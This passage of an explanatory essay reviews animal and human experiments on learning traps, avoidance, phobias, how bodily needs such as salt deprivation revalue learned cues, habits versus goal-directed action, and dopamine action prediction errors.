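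An animal that avoids a harm can also credit its own action for the harm's absence. In *The road not taken*, Vanlooy, Harris and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes false beliefs about losses last longer than false beliefs about gains. Participants drew coloured balls from two bags with identical contents. The researchers arranged the first 16 draws so that 12 came from one bag and four from the other, which led people to associate the first bag with the more common colour. The participants then learned which colour mattered and made 84 draws of their own.

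In the experiment on losses, with 301 people, the false belief barely changed when losses were rare. Participants thought the more common colour was about 9 percentage points more likely in the first bag before they chose freely, and 7 points more likely afterwards. When losses were common, the difference shrank from 14 points to 1. In the experiment on gains, with 300 other people, no significant bias remained in either group.

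Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that when a loss doesn't occur, people readily attribute its absence to whatever they did to avoid it. The result only weakly supports that idea, because the bias that remained was 7 points for rare losses and 4 points for frequent gains, and the two figures come from separate experiments.

### People who learn half a rule

Experiments with simple gambles provide mixed evidence for the hot stove effect. In *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, Fujikawa (2009) had 42 students choose 400 times between two unmarked buttons. One always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points 80 per cent of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students chose the risky button on only 48 per cent of trials. When it instead paid 32 points 10 per cent of the time, with the same average, they chose it on 22 per cent of trials. In earlier experiments with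 the same two gambles, people had chosen the risky button 63 and 28 per cent of the time, respectively.

In the first gamble, three students pressed the risky button exactly once in 400 trials, as we would expect if a bad first result had put them off. Two others never pressed it, so a bad result can't explain why they avoided it.

Rich and Gureckis (2015), in *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It*, note that the effect has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory with a single risky option. They found a stronger version in a task where nothing is random. Participants play a beekeeper who meets cartoon bees with different features, such as legs, wings and body pattern. Friendly bees give honey and dangerous ones sting. A bee is dangerous only if it has a particular combination of two features, such as six legs and stripes.

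A beekeeper stung by a striped bee with six legs may conclude that six legs mean danger. This rule prevents every further sting, so it seems to work perfectly. But the beekeeper also avoids spotted bees with six legs, which make up a third of the friendly bees, and so never learns about the honey.

In the 2015 experiment, 101 people played the game for 64 trials. One group saw whether each bee was dangerous even when they avoided it, and the other found out only by approaching. In a final test without feedback, the first group made the right choice 81.5 per cent of the time and the second 71.5 per cent. The second group also thought that 36 per cent of the bees were dangerous, when the true figure was 25 per cent.

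Rich and Gureckis simulated the task to find out what causes the mistake. A simulated learner that saw outcomes only when it approached kept avoiding some friendly bees. A second learner received the same amount of feedback about randomly chosen bees and did not develop this bias. The bias therefore came from which outcomes the first learner saw, not how many. It also disappeared when the simulated learner could not shift its attention towards one feature, although the learner then took longer to work out which bees were dangerous.

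In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) call a false belief of this kind that survives extensive experience a *learning trap*. Fewer than a quarter of participants in the 2018 study who had to approach a bee to learn about it discovered the two-feature rule, while most of those who always saw the outcome did, according to *Can losses help attenuate learning traps?* (Li, Gureckis and Hayes, 2021). The finding seems solid, as FORRT's replication database lists two successful replications in its entry *The limits of learning*. In one, the groups differed by 0.46 standard deviations, compared with 0.60 in the original.

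Early bad luck makes the trap more likely. Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, tested about 75 people in each of six conditions. With full feedback and bees in random order, 5 per cent followed a one-feature rule at the end. This rose to 21 per cent when people learned only about the bees they approached, and to 43 per cent when they also met dangerous bees before seeing one of the friendly types. People who mostly used a one-feature rule under these conditions finished with about 98 points, against 123 for those who used the full rule.

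Li and colleagues found that people escape the trap more often when losses are common. In a study of 215 people, they reversed the payoffs so that most bees lost people a point and only one combination earned three. Among those who learned only by approaching, the odds of using the full rule instead of the simple one were then about eight times as high in the final test. Li and colleagues think that losses make people pay closer attention. A simpler explanation is that the reversal turns the mistake into an overestimate of the bees' value, which reward can correct. In the original game, a one-feature rule makes people avoid bees that would have given honey. In the reversed game, half of the bees it leads them to approach sting, which shows them that the rule is wrong.

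### Fear that seems to confirm itself

Avoidance can't fully explain phobias, because someone with a phobia of dogs may walk past a friendly spaniel every morning and stay just as afraid. One possible explanation is that the learned prediction of danger triggers the innate fear reaction, with its racing heart, sweating and dread. The reaction is itself unpleasant, so the meeting goes badly even though the dog does nothing. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander calls a belief that shapes experience in this way a trapped prior.

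A small addition to the learning rule shows how this could work. Suppose that meeting the spaniel is in fact harmless, with a value of 0, but the person's estimate V is −10. The fear reaction makes the meeting feel bad in proportion to that estimate, so the reward is r = kV, where k measures how strongly the prediction affects the experience. If nothing follows the meeting, the update is:

V ← V + α(kV − V)

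With α = 0.5 and k = 0, the fear reaction adds nothing, and one meeting moves the estimate from −10 to −5. With k = 0.9, the first meeting feels like −9, so the estimate improves only to −9.5, and it takes 14 meetings to halve the estimate. With k = 1, the experience matches the prediction, so the error is zero and further meetings don't change the estimate.

The innate circuits that turn a threat into a fear reaction don't have to change for this to happen. One of their inputs is a learned prediction, so the reward signal is no longer an independent check on that prediction. The model is a simplification, and real phobias probably vary in how much they depend on this loop and how much on plain avoidance.

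Exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias, acts on both. The patient agrees to approach the feared thing, often in steps, and to stay there. Someone afraid of dogs might start with a photograph, then watch a small dog across a park, and later stroke one. Each step gives the patient the experience that avoidance had prevented. Starting with mild versions keeps the fear reaction small, so the encounter can turn out better than the patient predicted. This lowers k in the equation.

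Therapists also discourage safety behaviours, such as gripping a companion's arm or crossing the road at the last moment. A patient who does these things and is not bitten can credit the precaution and go on believing that dogs bite, much as Solomon's dogs could credit the jump.

The treatment works well for many people, but it seems to add a new prediction more than it erases the old one. The fear can return months later or in a place unlike the clinic. Fear also makes the patient avoid the dog, so to start the therapy they have to accept, on the therapist's word or from general knowledge, that the dog is probably safe.

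### What can replace the missing experience

The animal with the wasps could overcome its avoidance by exploring, which means sometimes choosing an option it currently rates lower. If it picked a place at random on one visit in ten, it would return to the risky place about once every 20 visits. A single good result there would raise the estimate above 1 again, and getting one would take about 40 visits on average. If the animal were then stung on its next visit, it would start avoiding the place again.

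To explore safely, a learner must know that it can survive a bad result, so random choices are a poor way to learn about dangers such as cliffs. A person may also have good reason not to explore. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gives the example of someone who never tries cigarettes for fear of coming to want them.

People explore, but they tend to stop too early. In the first 16 trials of the 2015 experiment, the group that could learn only by approaching bees approached more of them than the other group did, presumably to get information. In the last 16, it approached fewer of the friendly bees than the other group. Teodorescu and Erev found in *On the Decision to Explore New Alternatives* that people's willingness to try new options depends mainly on how trying them usually turns out, so people explore less where most new options disappoint, even if a few are excellent.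 Children may be less prone to stopping early. Liquin and Gopnik report in *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults in an approach-avoid task* that young children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and learned its true structure better, although exploring can lead to greater losses.

Trying an avoided option isn't always enough to correct its value estimate. A beekeeper who looks only at legs and tries six-legged bees will get honey from some and stings from others, and will see no pattern without noticing the stripes. The rats that could not tell two wells apart had the same difficulty, and more reward did not resolve it.

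A learner can also find out what reward an option would have given without choosing it. This was the most effective remedy in the bee experiments, where it cut the share of trapped learners from 21 to 5 per cent in Liu and colleagues' random-order conditions. But the participants already knew that honey earned one point and a sting lost three, so they could value an outcome just by seeing it. A diner who watches someone else enjoy tea jelly has not tasted it. To learn from watching, the diner has to know how closely the other person's tastes resemble their own. Outside the laboratory, people often cannot find out the results of choices nobody made.

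Advice requires less information about outcomes but more trust. In *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, Hayes, Young and colleagues (2025) let people play the bee game and then showed them which bees another player approached, but not the results. Nearly 40 per cent of those following a one-feature rule found the full rule after watching someone who used it. When the other player used their own one-feature rule, 93 per cent kept it. Watching someone who used the full rule worked unusually well, given that Rich and Gureckis had tried several changes to the task itself without success.

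In a second experiment, the other player followed a different one-feature rule that was equally wrong, and around 30 per cent of the trapped learners still found the right answer, so they can't simply have copied what they saw. Watching someone approach the bees they had been avoiding probably led them to try those bees, and they then learned from the honey they got. People who already knew the full rule mostly ignored bad examples, because they had tested those bees themselves.

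But advisers can have the same gaps in their experience. Denrell notes that people avoid products with poor reviews and mostly review what they buy, so an unfairly bad rating attracts few new reviews to correct it. People who consult the reviews then undervalue the product too.

Finally, the animal can imagine the outcome, as people seem to do when they value an untasted food from its ingredients. This helps only if the animal's model of the option is more accurate than its value estimate. If it knows that the wasps sting on only half of visits, it can calculate an expected value of 0.5 × 7 + 0.5 × (−3) = 2 and go back without any new experience. If it has only a memory of one sting, every visit it imagines will end in a sting, and rehearsing the visit will push its estimate from −0.75 towards −3.

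People may do something similar without meaning to. Rich and Gureckis cite experiments suggesting that people who get no feedback sometimes store the outcome they expected as if it had happened. Someone who avoids bees would then count each avoided bee as another dangerous one, and the false belief would grow stronger without evidence.

Imagining an outcome would correct an untested value estimate better if innate circuits could respond to the imagined outcome according to the body's current needs, as some experiments with salt-deprived rats suggest they can.

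## How a new bodily need changes learned values in rats

Very salty water normally disgusts rats, but it becomes pleasant when their bodies run short of salt. If a rat learned to avoid the water when it had plenty of salt, the value it learned is badly wrong once it runs short. Two sets of experiments seem to give conflicting results on whether the rat can correct that value before it tastes the water again.

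### A lever that rats had learned to avoid

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats that had never been short of salt. A metal lever came out of one wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted 9 per cent salt solution, about three times as salty as seawater, straight into the rat's mouth. Each rat needed a tube because rats won't usually drink water this salty. A lever on the opposite wall, with a different sound, came before a squirt of sugar solution, and nothing followed a third lever. Pressing the levers had no effect.

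The rats learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall when it appeared.

After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together produce the brain signals of severe salt loss. The next day the levers appeared without any liquid. The first time the rats saw the salt lever, they approached it and within a few seconds were sniffing, grasping and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. Over 80 per cent of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws, as rats do when they taste something pleasant, although no salt had reached their mouths.

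A cached value cannot explain this. Suppose the salt lever had a value of −1.3 after training. With no new error to change that value, the rats should still have avoided the lever when it first reappeared. Later appearances would have produced positive errors, because getting nothing is better than getting something disgusting. But those errors could only have raised the value towards 0, making the lever neutral rather than attractive.

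Later the same day, the salt squirts resumed. The rats now showed about 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the taste as on any earlier day, but the lever did not become more attractive. Several days later, when the rats' salt levels had recovered, the lever became partly repellent again. The rats had not tasted the strong solution in the meantime, and their last experience of it had been mostly pleasant. The lever's appeal therefore depended more on the rats' current need than on what had last followed it.

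In 21 other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been very active. When salt-deprived rats saw the salt lever, Fos was higher than in rats in a normal state by 1,700 per cent in part of the nucleus accumbens, more than 600 per cent in part of the ventral pallidum (which receives signals from the accumbens), and more than 450 per cent in the ventral tegmental area. Fos also rose in part of the prefrontal cortex, but the increase in the orbitofrontal cortex was not statistically significant. Salt deprivation without the lever had smaller effects in fewer areas. The percentages are rough because each condition had about five rats, and they can't show which area caused the change in behaviour.

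### A drink that rats kept working for

The psychologists Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine found a different result when rats had to work for an outcome. *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst* (Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson, 1992) reports one of their experiments, on 32 rats whose thirst changed after training.

For six days, the rats alternated between free access to water and 22.5 hours without it. Half of them tried a new flavoured drink on the three days they were thirsty, and the other half tried it on the three days they were not. All the rats then learned to press a lever for this drink while they were thirsty. After the last training session, half the rats in each group got free access to water and the rest stayed thirsty. The next day, every rat had half an hour with the lever. Pressing it no longer produced the drink, so the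 rats could not find out during the test how much they now liked it.

| First tried the drink when | Tested when | Presses, as a share of the last training session |
|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | Thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Thirsty | 66% |
| Thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Only the last group differed reliably from the others. Rats that were no longer thirsty pressed less if they had already tried the drink when not thirsty. If they had not, they pressed at least as much as rats that needed water. In a final session the lever produced the drink again. The rats that were not thirsty then pressed less, relative to their training, whichever state they had first tried the drink in, so the drink had become less rewarding to them.

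Dickinson and colleagues call this process *incentive learning*. An animal learns how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state by consuming it in that state. In this experiment, the learning took three half-hour sessions with the drink. The rats didn't need to practise pressing the lever while they were not thirsty. They had tried the drink before they used the lever, and they later combined what they knew about the drink and the lever.

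A second experiment confirmed that the rats knew which action produced which drink. Lopez and colleagues trained 24 rats to press a lever for one drink and pull a chain for another. Each rat had tried one drink when thirsty and the other when not. When tested while not thirsty, the rats worked less for the drink they had already tried in that state. A general loss of interest in the cage would have reduced both actions equally.

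Balleine found the same pattern when rats went from hungry to full, and Dickinson had found a similar one when they went from hungry to thirsty. Hendersen and Graham had found it even earlier in rats learning to avoid something. Their rats were kept in hot surroundings while they learned to avoid a heat lamp. In the cold, the lamp's warmth should have been welcome, but the rats kept avoiding it unless they had already felt it in the cold.

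### Salt or thirst, cue or action

The salt experiment differs from the thirst experiment in both the outcome and the behaviour. Salt might be a special case because a severe shortage can kill, so an animal that had to learn the value of salt by trial and error might die before it could benefit. But rats don't seem to adjust straight away when they have to work for salt either. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats failed to pursue actions that would have brought them salt.

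In a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and Nicholas, one group of rats pressed a lever to get salt water and received plain water for free, while the other group worked for plain water and got salt water for free. The experimenters then made the rats salt-deprived and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed it equally often, although only one group had ever earned salt that way. Rats did press more if they were salt-deprived and if they had tasted more salt in the cage. The new need seems to have made them generally eager in a place they associated with salt, without making them favour the action that had produced it.

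As with salt, a change in bodily need can sometimes immediately change how rats respond to food. In Balleine's hunger experiment, rats had to press a lever and then push open a flap to reach the food. Rats that had trained hungry and were now full kept pressing the lever but did not open the flap. Rats that had trained full and were now hungry pressed slowly but often opened the flap. The change in hunger altered the last step at once but not the earlier one, even though none of the rats had eaten the food in their new state. The smell of food behind the flap could have caused this, but a 1995 follow-up also found that incentive learning mattered more for actions further from the food.

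So the type of outcome probably matters less than how closely the cue or action is tied to it. A new need can quickly change how an animal responds to something that comes just before the outcome, but it often doesn't change the animal's willingness to take an earlier step.

### Recomputing a cue's value

Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, offer a formula for the change in cues. They distinguish between how much an animal enjoys a reward and how strongly a cue for that reward attracts it, which they call "wanting". In their model, the cue's attraction depends on the learned reward and on the state of the body when the animal meets the cue:

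W = r′ + γV(next)

W is the strength of wanting, and r′ is the learned reward r after an adjustment for bodily state. The adjustment depends on a number κ (kappa), which is 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, above 1 if the need is greater and below 1 if it is smaller. The model has two versions:

r′ = κr or r′ = r + log κ

If the salt has a learned value of −1.3, nothing follows it and κ rises to 5, multiplying by κ gives −6.5. The lever should then become even more repulsive. Adding ln κ, which is about 1.6, gives about 0.3 instead, and the lever becomes attractive. Zhang and colleagues therefore use multiplication when a need makes a good thing better and addition when it turns disgust into desire.

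Adding the same amount to every learned value also keeps the outcomes in the same order. A milder salt solution with a learned value of −0.5 would rise to 1.1 and still be valued above the stronger solution. If the model reversed the sign of every value, the most disgusting solution would become the most attractive, which the researchers consider unrealistic.

A temporary need does not overwrite what the animal learned in its normal state. The learned value stays at −1.3 throughout, so the lever can become repulsive again when κ returns to 1.

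Recordings from the ventral pallidum support the idea. Neurons there responded strongly to a tone that predicted sugar but not to one that predicted very salty water. When the rats became salt-deprived for the first time, the neurons responded to the salt tone at least as strongly as to the sugar tone, even though the rats had not yet tasted salt in that state. A rat cannot approach or nibble a tone, so the neurons were probably not just responding to the rat's movements.

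But the formula doesn't explain how the brain applies the salt adjustment to the right lever. If a rat had stored only the number −1.3 for each lever, it could not distinguish a lever that predicted salt from one that predicted an equally unpleasant electric shock, yet a shortage of salt should make only the salt lever attractive.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude that the rat must also have learned what the lever predicts. On their account, the lever reminds the rat of the taste of salt, and the brain evaluates that taste according to the body's current state. They call this "model-based" because it uses a learned model of which events lead to which. But these rats had no memory of strong salt tasting good, so the model alone could not have supplied the positive value. That value most plausibly came from an innate rule about salt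 and need.

Dayan and Berridge suggest that the brain may instead evaluate actions by remembering how pleasant the outcome was when the animal last experienced it. A rat that has only had a particular drink when thirsty would remember it as very good until it tried the drink again when not thirsty.

### A separate value for each need

A newer model reproduces the salt result without requiring the rat to represent what happens after the lever appears. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain learns a separate estimate for each kind of reward, such as food, water and salt. Each estimate has its own prediction error. To find the total value, the brain multiplies each estimate by the current need for that reward and adds the results:

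V = m₁V₁ + m₂V₂ + …

Suppose the lever predicts one unit of salt, and the weight on salt is normally −1 because that much salt is unpleasant, so the lever is worth −1. If salt deprivation changes the weight to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1, even though the rat still expects the same amount of salt. In a simulation, a learner that computes value this way switched from avoiding the lever to approaching it, while an ordinary temporal-difference learner kept avoiding it.

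The model works only if the brain already treats salt as a separate kind of reward, and Millidge and colleagues assume this category is innate. They found some evidence of separate errors for different rewards in older recordings from one monkey. Seven of 19 dopamine neurons responded differently to cues for juice and banana in a way the monkey's overall preferences did not explain. The sample is small and doesn't show that rats have a separate estimate for salt.

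The thirst experiment is harder for this model to explain. If the rats had a separate estimate for water and weighted it by thirst, they should have pressed less as soon as they were no longer thirsty, whether or not they had tried the drink in that state. This kind of value may control how rats respond to cues but have little influence on lever pressing, or the rats may not have classed the flavoured drink as water. Each explanation would need its own evidence.

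### How far ahead innate circuits can respond

Byrnes uses the division between the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem to explain both experiments. On this account, learned circuits send the hypothalamus and brainstem a general prediction of value and many narrower predictions about the body, such as that salt is about to reach the tongue. An innate circuit can combine the salt prediction with the body's current state. If the body is short of salt and salt seems to be coming, the circuit treats the situation as good.

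Byrnes proposes that the narrower predictions fade quickly when there is a delay or another step before the outcome, while the general prediction of value lasts across longer delays and more steps. The salt lever stayed out for eight seconds, and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew, so the lever triggered a strong prediction of salt. In the thirst experiment, the rat had to press the lever, go to an opening, push through a flap and drink. At the lever, it relied mainly on the general value, which it had learned when it was thirsty.

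On this view, the rat's brain had what it needed to make a better choice. Learned circuits linked the lever to the drink, and innate circuits had a rule that drinks are less rewarding when the rat isn't thirsty. But at the lever, the prediction of a drink was too weak to engage that rule.

Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily, after eating watermelon and later being sick from too much wine. The next morning, Dickinson was thirsty and set off to buy more watermelon, which still seemed appealing. Nausea began only near the stalls and turned to gagging at the first mouthful.

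The account fits the flap experiment and explains why a rat might keep working for food that it then doesn't eat. Whether the salt-deprived rats relied on an innate rule is less certain. Byrnes accepts that they may have been slightly short of salt earlier in life and eaten faintly salty food. They could then have learned that salt is good when they were short of it, and extended this to a much stronger taste.

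Such earlier experience is hard to rule out. Another laboratory found that thirsty rats worked more for a weak sugar solution even if they had never tried it when thirsty. The solution may have tasted enough like water for the rats to treat it as water, which they had often drunk when thirsty. An apparently instant adjustment to a new need can therefore come from earlier learning about a similar outcome.

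### Incentive learning without dopamine

If rats have to consume an outcome to update its value, a dopamine prediction error might be the mechanism. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011) tested this in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes* using flupenthixol, a drug that blocks both D1 and D2 dopamine receptors.

The researchers first checked the dose of flupenthixol in 16 rats. A sound that the rats associated with sugar solution normally made them visit the sugar dispenser and press a lever more often. After an injection of the drug, the sound had neither effect.

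In the main experiment, 32 rats learned to press a sequence of levers for sugar solution when they had gone only three hours without food. They later received the solution for free in two sessions, one after three hours without food and one after 23 hours. Half the rats received flupenthixol before both sessions, and half received an injection of salt water. The day after each session, Wassum and colleagues measured how much the rats pressed the first lever. The rats received no drug on these test days, and their presses earned no sugar.

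Rats without the drug visited the dispenser more often during the free session when they were very hungry, but flupenthixol prevented this increase. Greater hunger made both groups lick faster, which suggests the sugar tasted better to both. The next day, both groups also pressed the lever more than they did after the session with three hours of food deprivation. Blocking dopamine weakened the immediate effect of hunger on approach without detectably impairing what the rats learned from the taste.

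A statistical analysis favoured no effect of the drug on later pressing by between three and four to one, which is only modest support. The session also began soon after the injection, so some dopamine receptors may still have been working. But Dickinson and colleagues had reported a similar result in 2000, after several sessions with the drug. Wassum and colleagues had also found that incentive learning depends on a type of opioid receptor in the basolateral amygdala, which suggests another way the brain could update the value.

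The experiment is good evidence that some updates to a learned value don't require a normal dopamine error signal. A rat with that signal blocked can apparently still learn that food is better when it is hungry, provided it eats the food. The experiment doesn't rule out that dopamine sometimes contributes to incentive learning.

### What a new need can correct

The best evidence that innate circuits can revise a learned response without new experience comes from cues closely tied to salt. Levers are not the only such cues. Robinson and Berridge cite experiments in which newly salt-deprived rats drank more of an almond or banana solution that had previously come with salt, or returned to a place where they had tasted salt. Balleine's flap experiment suggests that hunger can similarly revise a learned response for food that is almost within reach.

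The innate circuits are much less effective at revising the value of an action that comes several steps before the outcome. In the experiments on food and drink, rats usually had to consume the food or drink in the new state before the action's value changed. The rats with the heat lamp also had to feel its warmth while they were cold.

Even an instant revision of a learned value accounts only for the change in need. In the test with the salt lever, the value of salt had changed, but salt also no longer followed the lever. The rats' innate circuits could respond to the expectation of salt but could not detect whether it was still correct. The rats kept nibbling a metal lever that wasn't salty and had never produced salt when they pressed it.

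## Habits and preferences that outlast their reward

The salt experiment made a disgusting taste good. Habit researchers usually do the reverse. They train a rat to work for a food, make the food disgusting, and test whether the rat still works for it. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it would refuse to eat is following something it learned earlier, even though its innate circuits have already responded to the change.

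### Testing a rat without feeding it

The procedure, *outcome devaluation*, has three stages.

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rat eats some pellets and then gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. After this it eats far less of the food. Control rats don't learn to connect the pellets with sickness.
3. The rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and the experimenter counts its presses.

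To press less in the third stage, the rat has to know that pressing produces pellets and take its new dislike of pellets into account (De Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018, *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*). Psychologists call an action that passes this test goal-directed. A *habit* is an action that a situation triggers and that continues even when the animal no longer wants the outcome.

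As in the thirst experiment, withholding the food during the test keeps the rat from learning about the food's new value. Suppose that pressing has a cached value of 1 after training, and that sickness has changed a pellet's reward from 1 to −1, as in the simulation in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Let the learning rate be 0.1. If the lever still delivered pellets and the rat ate them, the first press would produce an error of −1 − 1 = −2, and the cached value would fall to 0.8. After seven presses it would be below zero. The rat would soon stop pressing, but this would show only that it can learn from eating pellets it now finds unpleasant.

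When the lever delivers nothing, the first press produces an error of 0 − 1 = −1, and the cached value falls to 0.9. The same happens in the control rats, because the lever delivers nothing to them either. The test doesn't correct the cached value for the sickness, because the rats that got sick weren't pressing the lever at the time and don't get the pellets when they press it now. So if they press less than the controls, they must be using what they know about the pellets.

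### Overtrained rats

Christopher Adams showed in 1982 that the effect of devaluing a food can depend on the amount of training. *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children* (Klossek, Yu and Dickinson, 2011) reports that rats that had earned food with 100 presses before the devaluation pressed less if the food had become disgusting, while rats that had earned it with 500 presses pressed just as much whether it had or not.

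One explanation is that practice replaces knowledge of the outcome with a direct link between the lever and pressing it. Adams suggested another, that a rat that has eaten hundreds of identical pellets may stop predicting their particular taste and predict only something good. Because the sickness is associated with the taste, it doesn't affect this vaguer prediction. On this account, the overtrained rat still has a value estimate, but the estimate has lost the detail the rat needs to revise it.

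Long training doesn't always produce habits that outlast their reward. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla trained rats extensively on different actions that earned different foods, and the rats still adjusted when one food lost its value. Kosaki and Dickinson later tested whether the variety of food was the reason. All their rats received two foods, but some earned each food by pressing a different lever, while others earned one and got the other for free. Only the rats with two levers to choose between still adjusted when a food lost its value.

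A habit-like result does not require long training either. Klossek and colleagues had 42 children aged three and four touch pictures of butterflies on a screen to play short clips from two cartoons. Half the children could choose between two butterflies on every trial, and the other half saw one at a time. After about ten clips of each cartoon, the experimenters showed 15 clips in a row from one cartoon to make it boring. After that, touching the butterflies no longer played clips. Children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly for the fresher cartoon, but the repeated clips did not affect how the others responded. Choosing between outcomes may help children keep them in mind.

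*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that the effect of overtraining doesn't always replicate in rats, even with a single lever. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* likewise points to many studies in which actions stayed goal-directed after extensive training.

Experiments on the brain give better evidence that two separate processes can control the same press. Yin, Knowlton and Balleine (2004), in *Lesions of dorsolateral striatum preserve outcome expectancy but disrupt habit formation*, damaged the upper outer part of the striatum in some rats and gave others a sham operation. The rats then learned to press for sugar on an interval schedule, which tends to produce habits and in which a press produces sugar only after some time has passed. After the sugar was paired with sickness, both groups drank less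 of it, by similar amounts. In a test without sugar, the sham rats pressed as if the pairing had never happened, while the rats with lesions pressed less. A second experiment added rats with damage to the upper inner part of the striatum, and these did not significantly reduce their pressing.

Yin and colleagues made the lesions before training, so they prevented a habit from taking control rather than removing an existing one. A rat can evidently learn what a lever produces without the upper outer striatum, so the sham rats had probably learned it too. They had also learned to reject the sugar, so their brains probably held both of the facts they needed, but their pressing did not reflect them.

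### The search for habits in people

In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported the same effect of overtraining in a small study of 31 people. Participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterwards, but those with three days did not.

De Wit and colleagues then tried five times to produce habits by extending training.

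| Outcome | People | Training compared | More habitual after longer training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock to the wrist | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per cue | No |
| Loud noise in one ear | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per cue | No |
| Coins in a computer game | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per cue | No |
| Snacks, New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | No |
| Snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | No |

In the shock experiment, people pressed a pedal to prevent a shock to one wrist or the other. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one side, the share of trials on which people pressed the pedal for that side fell by 74 percentage points, compared with 2 points for the side still connected. In New York, people with three days of training had pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for those with one day, but both groups still cut back on the snack they were full of. The noise experiment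 came closest to an effect, but people with the most training were no more habitual than those with the least.

Two larger attempts to repeat Tricomi's experiment, by Pool and colleagues and by Gera and colleagues, also found no effect of longer training. But in both, most participants hardly changed their pressing after eating their fill, even with one day of training. Both groups proposed that the task creates habits so quickly that extra days add nothing.

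Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the snack because they didn't have to eat it immediately and could save it for later. A devaluation that fails in this way can look like a habit. To test this, they had 107 students earn money through pictures of diamonds and gold bars, then announced that one of the two would now cost them money. About two-thirds of the students adjusted strongly, and most of the rest adjusted somewhat. Longer training again failed to produce habits, as 77 per cent of the students with three days of training adjusted strongly, against 56 per cent of those with one day. Students who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued picture as more pleasant, and data from the two earlier studies showed a similar but weak relationship.

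In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) examined a different kind of test, in which responding starts to prevent the reward. It didn't reveal habits either.

The clearest successes in demonstrating habits in people come from limiting their time to respond. *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure* describes an experiment by Robert Hardwick and colleagues in which people learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. One group practised for 4,000 trials over four days and the other for about 40 trials. The experimenters then swapped the keys for two of the symbols. When people had very little time to respond, those with more practice pressed the old key more often. When they had more than 600 milliseconds, the groups did not differ.

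Devaluation tests may miss habits because they give people time to think. Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026), in *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, tested this idea by giving two groups the same six days of training, 1,440 trials in all. One group of 28 people then had to learn new responses to two of the four pictures. With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, they were right on 89 per cent of trials with unchanged pictures and 64 per cent with changed ones. When they had an extra 0.3 seconds, they gave the old responses 19 percentage points less often.

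The other group, of 29, learned that one of two outcomes had lost its value and that they should stop responding for it. Even with the least time to prepare, they held back on about 83 per cent of those trials, and having more time did not make their mistakes rarer. A measure that allowed for people's general tendency to do nothing when rushed showed slightly more habit under time pressure, but the effect was much smaller than in the first group. Some of the mistakes may have come from forgetting rather than habit. Over the six days, people's knowledge of which picture led to which outcome fell from 93 to 79 per cent, and those who remembered less tended to adjust less.

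The best human evidence comes from a task in which the correct key changes but the rewards stay the same. In this task, practice leaves people with a fast response that they can usually override if they have about half a second. The task doesn't show that people will keep working for something they no longer want.

Longer or more natural training could still produce such habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports producing them and argues that most laboratory training is too short and too concentrated, since everyday habits take weeks or months to form. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* also reports a reliable effect of overtraining, in a maze task. But the amount of repetition that most laboratories have tried has rarely been enough on its own. De Wit and colleagues suspect that when people with compulsive disorders fail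 devaluation tests, the cause is weak goal-directed control rather than unusually strong habits.

### A dopamine signal for repetition

To model their rats' behavior, Miller and colleagues had to include a tendency to repeat recent choices regardless of reward. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that could train such a tendency.

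Each mouse poked its nose into a central port and heard a burst of mostly low or mostly high tones, which told it whether to go left or right for water. The researchers measured dopamine in the ventral striatum and in the tail, at the back of the striatum. In the ventral striatum, dopamine followed the pattern of a reward prediction error. In the tail, it barely responded to reward but rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

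Greenstreet and colleagues argue that the signal in the tail is an *action prediction error*, the difference between what the animal does and how strongly the situation predicted that it would do it. A simplified version of the rule is:

H ← H + α(a − H)

H is how strongly a sound predicts a left turn, and a is 1 if the mouse turns left and 0 if it turns right. The error is a − H. A left turn that the sound didn't predict produces a large error, and a fully predicted one produces none.

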